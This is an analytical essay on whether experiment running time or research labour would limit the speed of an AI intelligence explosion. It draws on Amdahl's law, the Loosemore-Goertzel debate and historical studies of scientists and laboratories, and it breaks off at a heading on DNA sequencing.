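# Experiments or researchers: what would limit the speed of an AI intelligence explosion

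## What an intelligence explosion is, and what it means for an input to limit research

An intelligence explosion is a period in which artificial intelligence (AI) that improves AI makes progress much faster than people alone could. The idea appeared in the 1960s, when no machine could do research. By mid-August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour. But research needs experiments as well as thinking, and experiments take equipment, computing power and time. How fast an intelligence explosion could be depends on which of these inputs would limit research.

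Suppose a company has a thousand AI researchers, each working fifty times as fast as a good human researcher, and their next step depends on a test that takes three months. While the test runs, each of them does twelve and a half years of human work. They can reread the literature, rewrite their code and plan for every result they can think of, but they still have to wait for the result. If AI research is full of such tests, a huge supply of fast researchers speeds it up only somewhat. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) set out the opposing view that researchers this capable would find a quicker test.

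### Good's argument and the routes to an explosion

The term "intelligence explosion" comes from the statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The argument treats design as purely intellectual work. If design also takes trial and error, the argument needs a further premise about how fast the trials can go.

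Sixty years later, experts still disagree about the conclusion. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 workshop of AI researchers, forecasters and policy specialists. The participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible, but disagreed widely about how likely it is.

AI could improve AI in several ways, which call for different experiments. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, separate three feedback loops. In the first, AI writes better software, which includes training algorithms, artificial training data and more efficient use of computing power when a model runs. In the second, AI designs better chips. In the third, AI and robots build more chips. A software intelligence explosion is one driven by better algorithms and data alone, with the stock of chips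 held fixed. Most of the argument about speed concerns this route because it depends least on building factories.

Davidson and colleagues also estimate that the software loop has room for about thirteen factors of ten of improvement, chip technology about six, and chip production about five using energy captured on Earth. The software figure is the midpoint of a range from nine to seventeen and depends on a guess about a future model's training, and Davidson and colleagues call their work a rough research note. Room for improvement does not determine speed, so even large gains could come slowly. If each factor of ten in software needed twenty consecutive tests of three months each, all thirteen would take 65 years.

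### The steps of a research project

A research project can be divided into five steps: have an idea, design a test of it, build the test, run it, and interpret the result, which usually suggests the next idea. OpenAI divides its own research in much the same way (decide, design, build, run, analyze, communicate). Most of these steps consist of research labour, meaning the thinking, coding and judgement that people or AI systems supply. Waiting time is the part of a project that faster thinking does not shorten, and most of it occurs while the test runs.

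Running an experiment involves some labour as well as waiting, though. Toner and colleagues list watching a run to make sure it does not crash among a research engineer's ordinary tasks. Biomedicine is a clearer example. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) divides a project into nine tasks, of which only running the experiment is physical. Its worked example is a 36-month project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 of physical work. Biology fixes only three of those 12 months. The other nine are spent preparing, handling and measuring, which robots could do faster.

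Cognitive tasks can also involve long waits. Ethics approval, which Hebenstreit and colleagues class as a cognitive task, takes between 50 and 138 days on average. Peer review took 17 weeks in one study they cite, although each reviewer spent only about six hours on a round. Faster reviewers could shorten those six hours, but the rest is time spent in queues, which only a change in how journals work would remove.

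How long an experiment takes to run depends on its type. A physical experiment tests matter, organisms or devices, so its pace depends partly on physical processes. Somebody has to prepare the specimen, the facility may require a safety review, and the work has to fit the instrument's schedule. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026), written from Los Alamos National Laboratory, assumes that machines reason better and more cheaply than people and asks what would then limit science. Part of its answer is that reasoning cannot supply a measurement nobody has made. Pure mathematics is at the other extreme, because the problem, the candidate solutions and the decisive checks all fit inside a computer.

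AI research is much closer to mathematics than to medicine, but it still needs experiments. Researchers typically test an idea with a computational experiment, which runs on computers, such as training a small model. Nothing has to grow or heal, but the run occupies chips for some time. Those chips come from a limited stock of experiment compute, the computing power a company uses to test ideas rather than to train or serve a finished model. The two chip routes to an explosion also need physical experiments.

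### Too few tests, or a test that takes too long

People who say that experiments are the bottleneck can mean two different things. One is that a laboratory cannot run enough tests at once. DeBardeleben imagines a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose ten thousand compositions, simulations cut these to forty, the program picks six to synthesize, and only two fit the instrument's schedule. Money would solve this problem, because three such instruments could test all six.

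The other complaint is that a single test takes a long time. One of the eight senior biomedical researchers whom Hebenstreit and colleagues surveyed gave the example of a study that looks for an effect three months after treatment. A second clinic would let the team study another treatment at the same time, but it would not produce the first result any sooner.

Reports of accelerated science often fail to distinguish between running more experiments and finishing each one sooner. An automated chemistry system in the same review ran 688 experiments in eight days, sixteen at a time. A chemist working by hand would need about half a day for each, so the system completed experiments at roughly forty times the chemist's rate. But if all sixteen places were full day and night, each experiment took about four and a half hours, which is not a dramatic improvement on half a day. Most of the gain came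 from running many experiments at once, around the clock.

The time each test takes hardly matters to a laboratory with a long list of unrelated ideas to check, if it can run enough tests at once to get forty times as many answers a week. It matters a great deal when each test depends on the last. Toner and colleagues call this serial experimentation, and say that in many fields even the best experts cannot solve a problem by reasoning alone and have to use each result to design the next trial. With enough equipment, twelve unrelated three-month tests can be finished in three months, but twelve that each depend on the one before take three years.

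Extra equipment can save some of that time, but only by running many more tests. Suppose a test has ten possible results and each would need a different follow-up. A laboratory could run the first test and all ten follow-ups together, and finish two rounds in three months with eleven tests. Finishing three rounds in the same time would take 111 tests, and four rounds would take 1,111. Good judgement about which results are likely would reduce the number of tests, which is one way that thinking can substitute for waiting. Running the rounds together doesn't work when the second test needs something that the first one produces, such as a grown culture or a trained model.

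In computational experiments, limits on running time and computing power overlap a little, because a company can often finish a training run sooner by splitting it over more chips, up to a point. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports that most of the AI researchers questioned named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and one described a backlog of experiments waiting for computing power.

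### Binding constraints

An input is a binding constraint if more of it would speed up research while the other inputs stay fixed. There are usually several binding constraints at a time, although the word "bottleneck" suggests only one. In the search for a material, either more instrument time or better judgement about which two compositions to measure would help, so both are binding constraints. The number of proposed compositions barely limits the search, if at all, because the instrument would still measure only two if there were twenty thousand at the start instead of ten thousand.

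This makes evidence about bottlenecks hard to interpret. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026 as use of coding agents increased, but it notes that its computing power had also grown substantially since 2025. If both labour and experiment compute were limiting research, increases in each could have caused part of the rise, and the number of experiments isn't enough to tell how much each contributed.

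The effect of making one input very plentiful depends on whether it can replace the others. Two inputs are substitutes to the extent that more of one makes up for less of the other, and complements to the extent that each is of little use without the other. Thinking and experiments are partly substitutes and partly complements. A good simulation can rule out thousands of materials that would otherwise need testing, so thought and computing replace measurement. But as DeBardeleben points out, the simulation itself depends on measurements to show where its predictions hold. *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a contribution to an online debate about AI forecasts, argues for complements by analogy with a chain, which cannot be as strong as its strongest link. Its author accepts that choosing experiments very well can partly make up for carrying them out slowly,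 and the central question in the dispute is how much.

### Amdahl's law

The simplest model of the problem comes from computer engineering. The computer architect Gene Amdahl was arguing against machines made of many processors, on the ground that some parts of a program must run in sequence and gain nothing from the extra hardware. Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, gave his name to the formula that engineers now use for this. Let *w* be the share of a project that consists of waiting, and let thinking become *s* times faster. Then

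speed-up = 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*)

A project might be 30% waiting and 70% thinking. If the thinking becomes ten times faster, the waiting still takes 0.30 of the original time and the thinking takes 0.07, so the project goes 1/(0.30 + 0.07) = 2.7 times faster. With infinitely fast thinking, the 0.07 falls to zero and the project reaches its maximum speed-up of 1/0.30 = 3.3 times.

| Share of the project that does not speed up | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Rest infinitely fast |
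|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 95% | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

The limit depends almost entirely on the left-hand column, and sceptics about AI in science tend to choose large numbers for it. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) supposes that AI could address perhaps 30% of what slows commercial aviation, with prototypes, physical tests and regulators accounting for the rest. This gives a limit of 1.4. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman supposes that AI speeds up only the literature review and the hypotheses, which make up 5% of a project. This gives the bottom row. Both authors chose these shares as illustrations and did not measure them.

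The formula also shows that the main constraint changes as thinking gets faster. In the project that is 30% waiting, doubling the speed of thought makes the whole project 1.5 times faster, while halving the wait makes it only 1.2 times faster. Once thinking is ten times faster, waiting takes up 81% of the remaining time. Doubling the speed of thought again then raises the overall speedup from 2.7 to 3.0, while halving the wait raises it to 4.5. Hebenstreit and colleagues find the same pattern in a 36-month project when cognitive work becomes 100 times faster and compressible laboratory work 25 times faster. The project shrinks to 3.6 months, and the three months fixed by biology grow from 8% of the total to 83%. Even that tenfold gain is generous, because it counts the work of ethics committees and journals as cognitive work that also becomes 100 times faster. Seven of the eight researchers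 they surveyed thought the figure for running experiments was too high.

The slow part of a project can be human work rather than waiting. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to work by AI agents, and treats the human thinking that new problems require as the slow part. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks. A more capable AI could remove these limits by taking over the human share, but a three-month test would still take three months.

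Amdahl's law assumes a fixed piece of work, which research rarely is. Researchers who finish their thinking early can start other projects, so a field may produce far more results even though no single project exceeds its maximum speed-up. This helps to the extent that there is equipment for the extra tests and the projects don't need one another's results. The law also treats the length of the wait as fixed. If the researchers in the example replaced the three-month test with a three-week one, the same tenfold gain in thinking would make the project about seven times faster instead of 2.7, and the maximum speed-up would rise above 3.3.

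## The 2011 argument that scientists are scarcer than fast experiments, and its critics

On 19 January 2011 the futurist Anders Sandberg asked members of the Extropy email list what would limit the speed at which intelligence can amplify itself. He had been struck by how confident some participants in a workshop on intelligence explosions were about the speed. Some expected AI to improve itself much faster than society could adapt, and others expected it to improve slowly enough for several superintelligent systems to emerge. Sandberg suggested seven limiting factors: economic growth, investment, the gathering of information through experiments, software complexity, hardware supply, bandwidth, and speed-of-light delays. He also asked how to find out which mattered most.

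Loosemore and Goertzel, both AI researchers, replied in an article two months later, dismissing each item on the list. Their reply on experiments is short and rests mostly on general reasoning and their impressions of how research works.

### The argument step by step

Loosemore and Goertzel begin by conceding that slow experiments could limit an AI's progress. They think the quickest way for an AI to become more intelligent is probably to move to faster hardware. It would need a hardware laboratory for that, and some of the experiments might be slow. Extra intelligence might not speed these up, just as nine women cannot produce a baby in one month.

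Nobody can tell in advance which experiments cannot be sped up. A researcher studying how chips are made may have to wait for a silicon crystal to grow, which looks like a delay imposed by physics. Loosemore and Goertzel suggest that a cleverer experimenter might get the same information sooner from a set of very small experiments. They add that nanoscale engineering could make many slow processes radically faster, and that known physics sets no speed limit close to the pace of today's experiments. One early reader objected in a LessWrong thread that an AI would have to invent the tiny experiments and the nanotechnology without already having them. This objection is fair for the start of the process, when the AI would have to work at the speed of existing laboratories.

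Loosemore and Goertzel's next premise is that research today is short of scientists. They say that the supply and cost of intelligent, experienced people strongly limit advanced projects, and that anyone in research and development would probably agree.

From this Loosemore and Goertzel argue that experiments cannot also be at their limit, because it would be a strange coincidence if laboratories had run out of affordable scientists and had independently reached the greatest possible speed of experimentation. Twice as many scientists, they argue, would surely include some who discovered faster methods. They add that companies complain that research staff are expensive and hard to find, but not that nature is too slow. They conclude that any limit on the speed of experiments would be reached only later, and that it is unlikely to stop an explosion.

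### Faster thinking and faster discovery

Loosemore and Goertzel describe an explosion that takes AI from human level to between 100 and 1,000 times human level. In one passage, an AI at 1,000 times human level makes discoveries at 1,000 times the human rate. In another, the increase is mainly in the speed of thought. Faster thought speeds up discovery by the same factor only if experiments keep up, which is the point in dispute. They acknowledge this near the end, writing that a single year might bring a thousand years of science if slow physical experiments did not get in the way.

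Loosemore and Goertzel would also count a climb that took a century as an explosion of sorts. Arguing that experiments could not prevent such a slow climb is much easier than arguing that they could not stretch a two-year climb into a century. Most people who worry about an intelligence explosion care whether it takes two years or a century.

They took some comfort from their expectation that computer hardware would become up to a thousand times faster even without AI's help. That expectation was already doubtful. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, observed that the speed at which processors carry out sequential steps had barely risen since 2004, although Intel had kept building new factories.

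### Critics who doubt that thinking is enough

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, had already made the opposite case in *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog The Technium. Thinkism is his name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. Kelly expects that not much will happen the day after a smarter-than-human AI appears. He argues that no intelligence could work out how cells age by reading the existing literature, because the necessary data are not in it. Experiments on living things take days, months or years because the cell's metabolism limits their speed. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A simulation can run quickly, but somebody still has to check it against the real thing.

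Kelly takes his examples from biology, fusion and particle physics, where experiments are slowest, and doesn't discuss research whose experiments run on computers. He also claims less than the essay's tone suggests. He has no doubt that AI can accelerate science, hopes it will do so significantly, and denies only that results will be instant. A tenfold speed-up of medicine would be consistent with everything he says about cells.

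*Think Twice* (2013), a blogger's reply to Kelly, lists four ways to get around slow experiments: run each one faster, run them more efficiently, run many at once, and choose better ones. It suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one could learn only from a thousand, but gives no example. Running many experiments at once also does little to help when each test depends on the one before it.

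The philosopher David Thorstad puts the burden of proof on people who predict an explosion. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) gives five reasons to expect growth in machine intelligence to slow down, one of which is that a single bottleneck is enough to slow it. If nine-tenths of a process speeds up and the rest does not, Amdahl's law limits the gain to a factor of ten. Improving hardware requires mines, factories, manufacturing equipment and energy. Thorstad accepts that all of these might speed up, but finds it implausible that they would all become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

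This argument is persuasive against an overnight explosion, but less so against one that takes ten years. The limit of ten holds only while the slow tenth stays slow, and researchers would have a strong reason to speed it up, because nothing else would be holding them back. Mines and factories also matter much less to a software intelligence explosion, which needs no new chips. Thorstad worries that existing algorithms may already be close to the best achievable, but Davidson and colleagues' rough estimate that software could still improve by thirteen factors of ten suggests otherwise.

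Loosemore and Goertzel's article became a book chapter in 2012, published with a response by Peter Bishop, a professional futurist. Bishop examines the article's assumptions and leaves the technical details to others. He complains that the article never defines an explosive rate. Humans creating the AI would be the only example of one intelligent species creating another, and by his count that would have taken some 50,000 years. He thinks further development is likely, but that nobody knows whether it would be explosive.

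Loosemore and Goertzel treat an AI's understanding of its own design as an absolute prerequisite for an explosion. Bishop also objects that people might build an AI out of neural networks, whose judgements neither they nor the AI could explain. He doesn't discuss experiments, but a lack of understanding makes them more necessary. An engineer who understands a bridge can calculate the effect of a thicker cable, but somebody who doesn't understand a system has to change it and see what happens. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks that nobody fully understands, so AI research depends more on trial and error than it would if AI had developed as Loosemore and Goertzel assumed.

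### How much data a better mind needs

Yudkowsky makes the boldest claim for thinking over experiment. In a short-story passage that the computational physicist titotal quotes and criticizes, he imagines a superintelligence that sees the world through a webcam. By the third frame of a falling apple, he writes, it would be considering general relativity, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

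titotal replies that the necessary evidence isn't in the pictures. Two apples do attract each other, but a gentle breeze pushes on them with billions of times as much force. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a special balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind. The evidence for general relativity came from equally specialized observations, such as centuries of precise measurements of Mercury's orbit. More video would not help, because frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

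titotal is right that some data are useless for some questions, however good the mind that studies them. But it is still valuable to think of the right theory early, because a researcher who has it in mind knows which measurement to make. A simple example gives an idea of how valuable. Suppose that there are 1,000 equally likely explanations of some effect, and that every test has a yes-or-no result. If each test rules out only a tenth of the remaining explanations, a researcher needs 66 tests in a row to get down to one. The best possible test rules out half of them, so a perfect researcher needs ten. Better judgement makes the work almost seven times faster here, but no researcher, however intelligent, can reliably finish in fewer than ten tests of this kind.

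More informative tests would get past that limit. If each test had 32 distinguishable results instead of two, two tests could be enough. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online material for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, recommends something similar. An AI for which thinking takes little effort could run many complicated tests together and then untangle the confusing data. It could also look for devices that speed up experiments. For instance, instead of ordering drugs from a laboratory one by one, it might order a single bacterium with the genes to make all of them.

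These ideas are more realistic than the webcam. Biologists already test thousands of genetic changes in a single dish and use DNA sequencing to sort out the results. But such methods mostly reduce the number of tests that must be run one after another. The remaining tests can still be slow unless an early sign predicts their results.

### Why it would be no coincidence

The premise about coincidence is true if it refers to physical limits, since it would be remarkable if laboratories had run short of talent just when experiments became as fast as physics allows. But people who think that experiments would slow an intelligence explosion need only believe that current experimental methods are slow enough to hold research back. A laboratory can spend three months on a test that could in principle take three weeks, because nobody has invented the faster version. So the premise implies that experiments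 could be faster, but not how long it would take to find the improvements.

Laboratories are also often short of scientists and experiments at the same time. Elsewhere in their article, Loosemore and Goertzel argue that the brain's biological materials and the speed of light are unlikely to limit intelligence at exactly the same level, which is reasonable, since it is hard to see what would have matched the two limits. In a laboratory, however, whoever controls the budget can match them. If another instrument would add more to the results than another scientist at the same price, a sensible director buys the instrument. The director keeps shifting money until a little more spent on either brings the same return, at which point both are binding constraints.

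A small model makes this concrete. Suppose that the rate of progress depends on staff and experiments as follows:

rate = √(staff × experiments)

The laboratory has a budget of 100, and each unit of staff or experiments costs 1.

| Staff | Experiments | Rate | Gain from one more unit of staff | Gain from one more unit of experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
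| 20 | 80 | 40 | 0.99 | 0.25 |

A director who starts with 80 units of staff gains by moving money into experiments until the split is 50/50. At that point, 10% more staff would raise the rate to √(55 × 50) = 52.4, an increase of 4.9%, and 10% more experiments would raise it by the same amount. The director could truthfully complain about a shortage of scientists, but that would not be evidence that experiments were plentiful.

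In a real laboratory, a grant may pay for salaries but not equipment, or good people may be unavailable at any price the laboratory can afford. In the second case, scientists could be much scarcer than experiments, as Loosemore and Goertzel believe, but somebody would have to check whether this is true of particular laboratories.

The model doesn't support the sceptics either. A balanced budget shows what a little more staff would be worth at today's prices, but an intelligence explosion would add far more than a little research labour. If AI multiplied the staff by a hundred and the experiments stayed at 50, the rate would be √(5,000 × 50) = 500, which is ten times the original rate and enough to fit a decade of progress into a year. But under the same formula, a thousandfold increase in labour alone would make research only about 32 times faster, and a thousandfold speedup would take a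 million times as much labour.

All of these figures depend on the square root. Suppose instead that every experiment needed exactly one unit of staff, and that staff without an experiment achieved nothing. The best split would still be 50/50, but having a hundred times the staff without adding experiments would achieve nothing more. How a laboratory divides its money today is therefore compatible with either a tenfold speed-up or none. The speed-up depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments when there is far more thinking than anyone has yet been able to buy.

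### Waits that no budget can shorten

A director can balance only what money buys, and money often cannot make a single test finish sooner. So there is no reason to expect the length of a test to limit research about as much as staff or equipment does. It might limit research much more, or hardly at all.

For the same reason, companies' complaints about a lack of staff are weak evidence. A company waiting three months for a result usually works on other projects in the meantime and needs people for those, so it would complain even if no single project could go any faster. People also tend to complain about things that somebody could change. Salaries can be negotiated, while a manager who has always known that a study takes three months just plans for it. Loosemore and Goertzel themselves call these reports anecdotal.

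Yudkowsky's better test is whether laboratories keep their instruments running. Most close at night so that the researchers can sleep, and he argues that nobody would leave instruments idle for so many hours if they were the scarcer input. Operators of telescopes and particle accelerators, however, schedule every minute, so astronomers who thought twice as fast might still be limited by telescope time. Pure mathematics is at the other extreme, because the speed of human thought was almost its only limit when he wrote.

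The test can mislead when experiments continue after everybody has gone home, as cell cultures and AI training runs do. For AI research, it makes more sense to ask whether the chips are ever idle, and one researcher Forethought questioned described a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. By that standard, AI research looks more like astronomy than like a laboratory that closes in the evening.

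Yudkowsky also gives a reason to doubt how much extra scientists would achieve. He thinks science has gained surprisingly little from the growing number of scientists. The world changed no more, relatively, between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, although there were far more scientists in the later period. Intel could, with some difficulty, have afforded to double its research staff to bring out new generations of chips at twice the rate, but it did not. He infers that Intel expected most of its future gains to come from discoveries that depended on current ones. These are impressions, and he admits that he knows most of the fields only from a distance.

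The implications for AI depend on the cause. If science gains little from extra people because discoveries have to build on one another, a million AI researchers would have the same trouble. If the cause is that experts take decades to train and bureaucracies waste good ideas, AI researchers might avoid most of the problem, since a company can make as many copies of its best one as its chips can run. Yudkowsky mainly blames human institutions, but he has no measurements to separate the two explanations.

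If instruments did become the main constraint, he expects investment to flow into better ones, as in the budget example. Progress might still be slow, because building a new machine takes much longer than rewriting software. He compares this delay with one in the first nuclear reactor, started in Chicago in 1942, where a very small share of slow steps slowed the whole process. About 99.4% of the reactor's neutrons appeared immediately and 0.6% after a delay. The immediate neutrons were not quite enough to keep the reaction growing, so it could grow only as fast as the delayed ones arrived, and its output doubled every two minutes. If immediate neutrons alone had produced the same growth from one generation to the next, output would have doubled every tenth of a second, more than a thousand times faster.

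The comparison also shows that if AI could keep improving through software changes it could test quickly, slow steps such as building new instruments would add to growth without setting its pace. They would set the pace only if the quick improvements ran out or were too small to sustain growth on their own.

Yudkowsky concludes that a very fast AI might well spend much of its time waiting for the physical world, but that the total wait might not look long to people outside. The AI would use the time to find the quickest route to better tools. His main example was that if thought alone could predict protein structures, molecular nanotechnology would probably follow very soon. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved structure prediction in 2020, after training on structures that laboratories had measured over several decades, but molecular nanotechnology has not followed. This doesn't refute him,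 because AlphaFold is far from the general superintelligence he had in mind, but it suggests that solving a hard problem by computation may leave a lot of laboratory work to do.

### Which premises survive

It is hard to dispute two of Loosemore and Goertzel's premises, that experiments do not yet run as fast as physics allows and that more capable researchers would find some faster methods. Their appeal to coincidence adds little, because an ordinary budget limits both staff and experiments. Their claim that scientists are the scarcer input needs evidence, and it probably holds in some fields but not others, as the contrast between mathematics and astronomy suggests.

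The article barely defends the premise its conclusion depends on most, that experimental methods would improve fast enough to keep up with thought. For research to go a hundred times faster with the same sequence of tests, a three-month test would have to take less than a day. For a thousandfold speedup, it would have to take about two hours.

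## Evidence from the history of science: people, laboratories and faster instruments

Comparing laboratories is a poor way to check Loosemore and Goertzel's claim that scientists are scarcer than experiments, because successful laboratories attract both good people and good equipment. Some economists have instead looked for events, such as a purge, a fire or the collapse of a country, that changed one of the two for reasons unrelated to science. The change in output that followed gives an idea of how much that input mattered.

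### Dismissed scientists and bombed buildings

In 1933 the Nazi government began to dismiss Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities, and after annexing Austria in 1938 it did the same there. A few years later, Allied bombing destroyed many university buildings. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) used both events to study departments of physics, chemistry and mathematics. Neither the dismissals nor the bombing singled out departments whose research was already declining, so the unaffected departments give a reasonable idea of what the others would have produced without these losses.

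Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how far departments typically were from the average). Losing 10% of its physical capital reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations. In the short run, then, losing scientists reduced output about four times as much. The difference was even larger in the long run, because the bombed departments recovered, while those that had lost scientists were still producing less in 1980.

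This is the best historical evidence for Loosemore and Goertzel's view, but it probably overstates the importance of researchers relative to equipment. The dismissed scientists were better than average, so a department that lost 10% of its people often lost more than 10% of its talent. Damage to buildings is also only a rough measure of lost equipment, and mathematics departments had few instruments to lose.

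Two of Waldinger's other studies, summarized in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012), found that doctoral students suffered when their supervisors were forced out, but that the colleagues left behind published as much as before. The loss of scientists seems to have done lasting damage mainly because equally good replacements were hard to find and train. A company that can copy its best AI researcher would not have that difficulty.

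### What a laboratory fire destroys

Equipment looks much more important in studies of individual laboratories. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, collected 102 fires, storms, technical failures, attacks by activists and similar events that damaged laboratories between 1980 and 2012 without human casualties. They matched each of the 244 affected laboratory heads with a scientist at another institution who had a similar field, career and publication record, and compared the two groups for up to 20 years after the event.

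The affected scientists published 16% fewer papers, or about 0.6 fewer a year, and their output still showed no sign of recovery after 20 years. Their most influential work fell most, with 28% fewer papers in the top 5% by citations, compared with 14% fewer in the bottom half.

Two comparisons suggest that the lost equipment was responsible, rather than shock or disruption. Scientists in the same departments whose own laboratories escaped damage published as much as before. The affected scientists published 18% fewer papers as last author, but no fewer as first author. In most sciences the last author heads the laboratory that provided the equipment and the first author did most of the work, so the affected scientists could evidently still think and write as well as before.

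The effect depended heavily on what the laboratory had lost. Baruffaldi and Gaessler distinguish generic equipment, which scientists can buy, from specialized equipment and materials, which scientists make for their own research. The percentages below are converted from their estimates for papers weighted by journal standing.

| Laboratories | Change in output |
|---|---|
| All affected laboratories | −18% |
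| Lost only generic equipment | −6% (statistically indistinguishable from zero) |
| Lost some specialized equipment or materials | −24% |
| Newer than the median laboratory | −26% |
| Older than the median laboratory | −12% |
| Among the oldest third, and lost only off-the-shelf equipment | +63% |

One example of a specialized loss is a 2002 fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, which destroyed genetic strains that one scientist had spent 14 years developing and thought might take as long to replace. Such losses also help to explain the difference from Waldinger's result, because a university can rebuild a lecture hall and buy new microscopes but has to breed strains like these again. Waldinger also followed whole departments, which can hire new people with projects of their own, whereas Baruffaldi and Gaessler followed individuals, who had to continue without what they had lost.

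Specialized equipment is partly the product of earlier research labour, so its loss does not show that equipment itself is the scarce input. In Baruffaldi and Gaessler's model, scientists create specialized equipment by spending their own time working with generic equipment. One affected scientist lost six instruments that the laboratory had spent six years developing from scratch. A large team of AI engineers might redesign such instruments in weeks and then wait only for the parts. It could not recreate a strain of mice that quickly, because each generation has to grow up before it can breed. The 14 years at Santa Cruz must have included both kinds of work, but they cannot be separated using the study's data.

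The last row of the table is better evidence that equipment was limiting research. These scientists had worked for a long time in the same laboratory, lost ordinary equipment in a fire and usually received some money or material to replace it. Their output then rose by more than half, although they were no more able than before. Many scientists may therefore be working with tools that hold them back without anyone noticing. But the estimate comes from a small part of the sample, and some of the scientists also moved to better buildings. Baruffaldi and Gaessler warn that comparisons between types of laboratory don't prove cause and effect.

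These studies also don't cover any event that removed scientists but spared equipment, so they cannot show which matters more. One scientist's loss also doesn't necessarily slow a field down. If a rival with an intact laboratory makes the same discovery a year later than the first scientist would have, science has lost a year, however long the first scientist takes to recover.

### The arrival of the Soviet mathematicians

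An intelligence explosion would add researchers, and one of the closest historical parallels is the emigration of Soviet mathematicians after the Soviet Union collapsed. Mathematics needs hardly any equipment, so more people might be expected to produce proportionally more results. Until about 1990, Soviet mathematicians had little contact with the West and specialized in different subjects. They wrote 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 papers in statistics for every American one. After the collapse, more than 1,000 of them emigrated, 336 to the United States.

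The United States had about 29,000 active mathematicians, so the newcomers added only about 1%. But they were exceptionally productive and soon wrote about 12% of the American papers in the ten fields most associated with Soviet mathematics. Borjas and Doran compared American mathematicians who had worked on Soviet-style subjects before 1990 with those who had not. If American mathematics had lacked the newcomers' ideas, the first group should have benefited most.

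Instead, American mathematicians whose subjects overlapped with the Soviets' published less. Borjas and Doran estimate that an American whose subjects matched the Soviet ones perfectly would have written 2.2 fewer papers between 1992 and 2008 than one whose subjects were unrelated. The average American mathematician wrote 6.8 papers in that period. Few people were at either extreme, but the quarter of American mathematicians whose work was most similar to the Soviets' wrote 4,015 papers a year between 1992 and 1999, about 1,000 fewer than expected from their earlier careers. The loss had not faded by 2000–2008 and may have grown, since mathematicians who leave research rarely return.

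American output as a whole hardly changed. Based on the pre-1992 record, Borjas and Doran expected the existing mathematicians to write 9,482 papers a year in the 1990s. Those mathematicians wrote 8,875 and the émigrés wrote 371, for a total of 9,245.

The main reason was probably a shortage of jobs. Mathematics departments that award doctorates had 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later. The chair of Harvard's mathematics department and the university's president asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in, and every foundation refused. So the newcomers took posts that younger Americans would otherwise have filled, and some of those Americans moved to universities where they had to teach more or left for Wall Street. Journal space and readers' attention were also limited.

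So even in a subject without experiments, other constraints can limit how much extra researchers add. AI researchers wouldn't need university posts, but they would need chips to run on, and somebody would have to read and use their results.

The finding is uncertain. A second calculation, covering 1992 to 2008, estimates that the influx raised American output by 284 papers a year, but the margin of error includes both zero and 433, the émigrés' full contribution. Counting papers may also miss the most valuable effects. Persi Diaconis, then at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. Then he met Soviet mathematicians who had done a lot of work on similar problems. Such help depends on newcomers knowing different things, so a million copies of one AI system might offer less of it than 336 people from another tradition.

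### Eighteen times as many chip researchers

Over longer periods, research labour has grown much more. For decades the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years, a trend called Moore's law. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculate that keeping up this pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also find that research effort has risen sharply and output per researcher has fallen in other industries and in individual companies.

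Output per researcher can fall for several reasons, so this evidence does not prove that extra researchers achieve little because experiments hold them back. If a company hired 18 times as many engineers but had only one production line for testing their designs, each engineer would wait longer for a turn and output per engineer would fall. But it would also fall if testing were instant and the easy improvements were already gone, or if several companies were solving the same problem separately.

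Bloom and colleagues count researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, so a company that buys a million-dollar test instrument appears to have hired several more people. The eighteenfold increase is therefore an increase in spending on everything that research requires. It is good evidence that progress became more expensive, but it cannot show whether people or experiments were scarce.

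Research effort rose eighteenfold over about four decades, doubling roughly every ten years, just to keep progress steady. If AI research follows the same pattern, part of any growth in the AI workforce would only offset the rising difficulty of research.

### DNA sequencing

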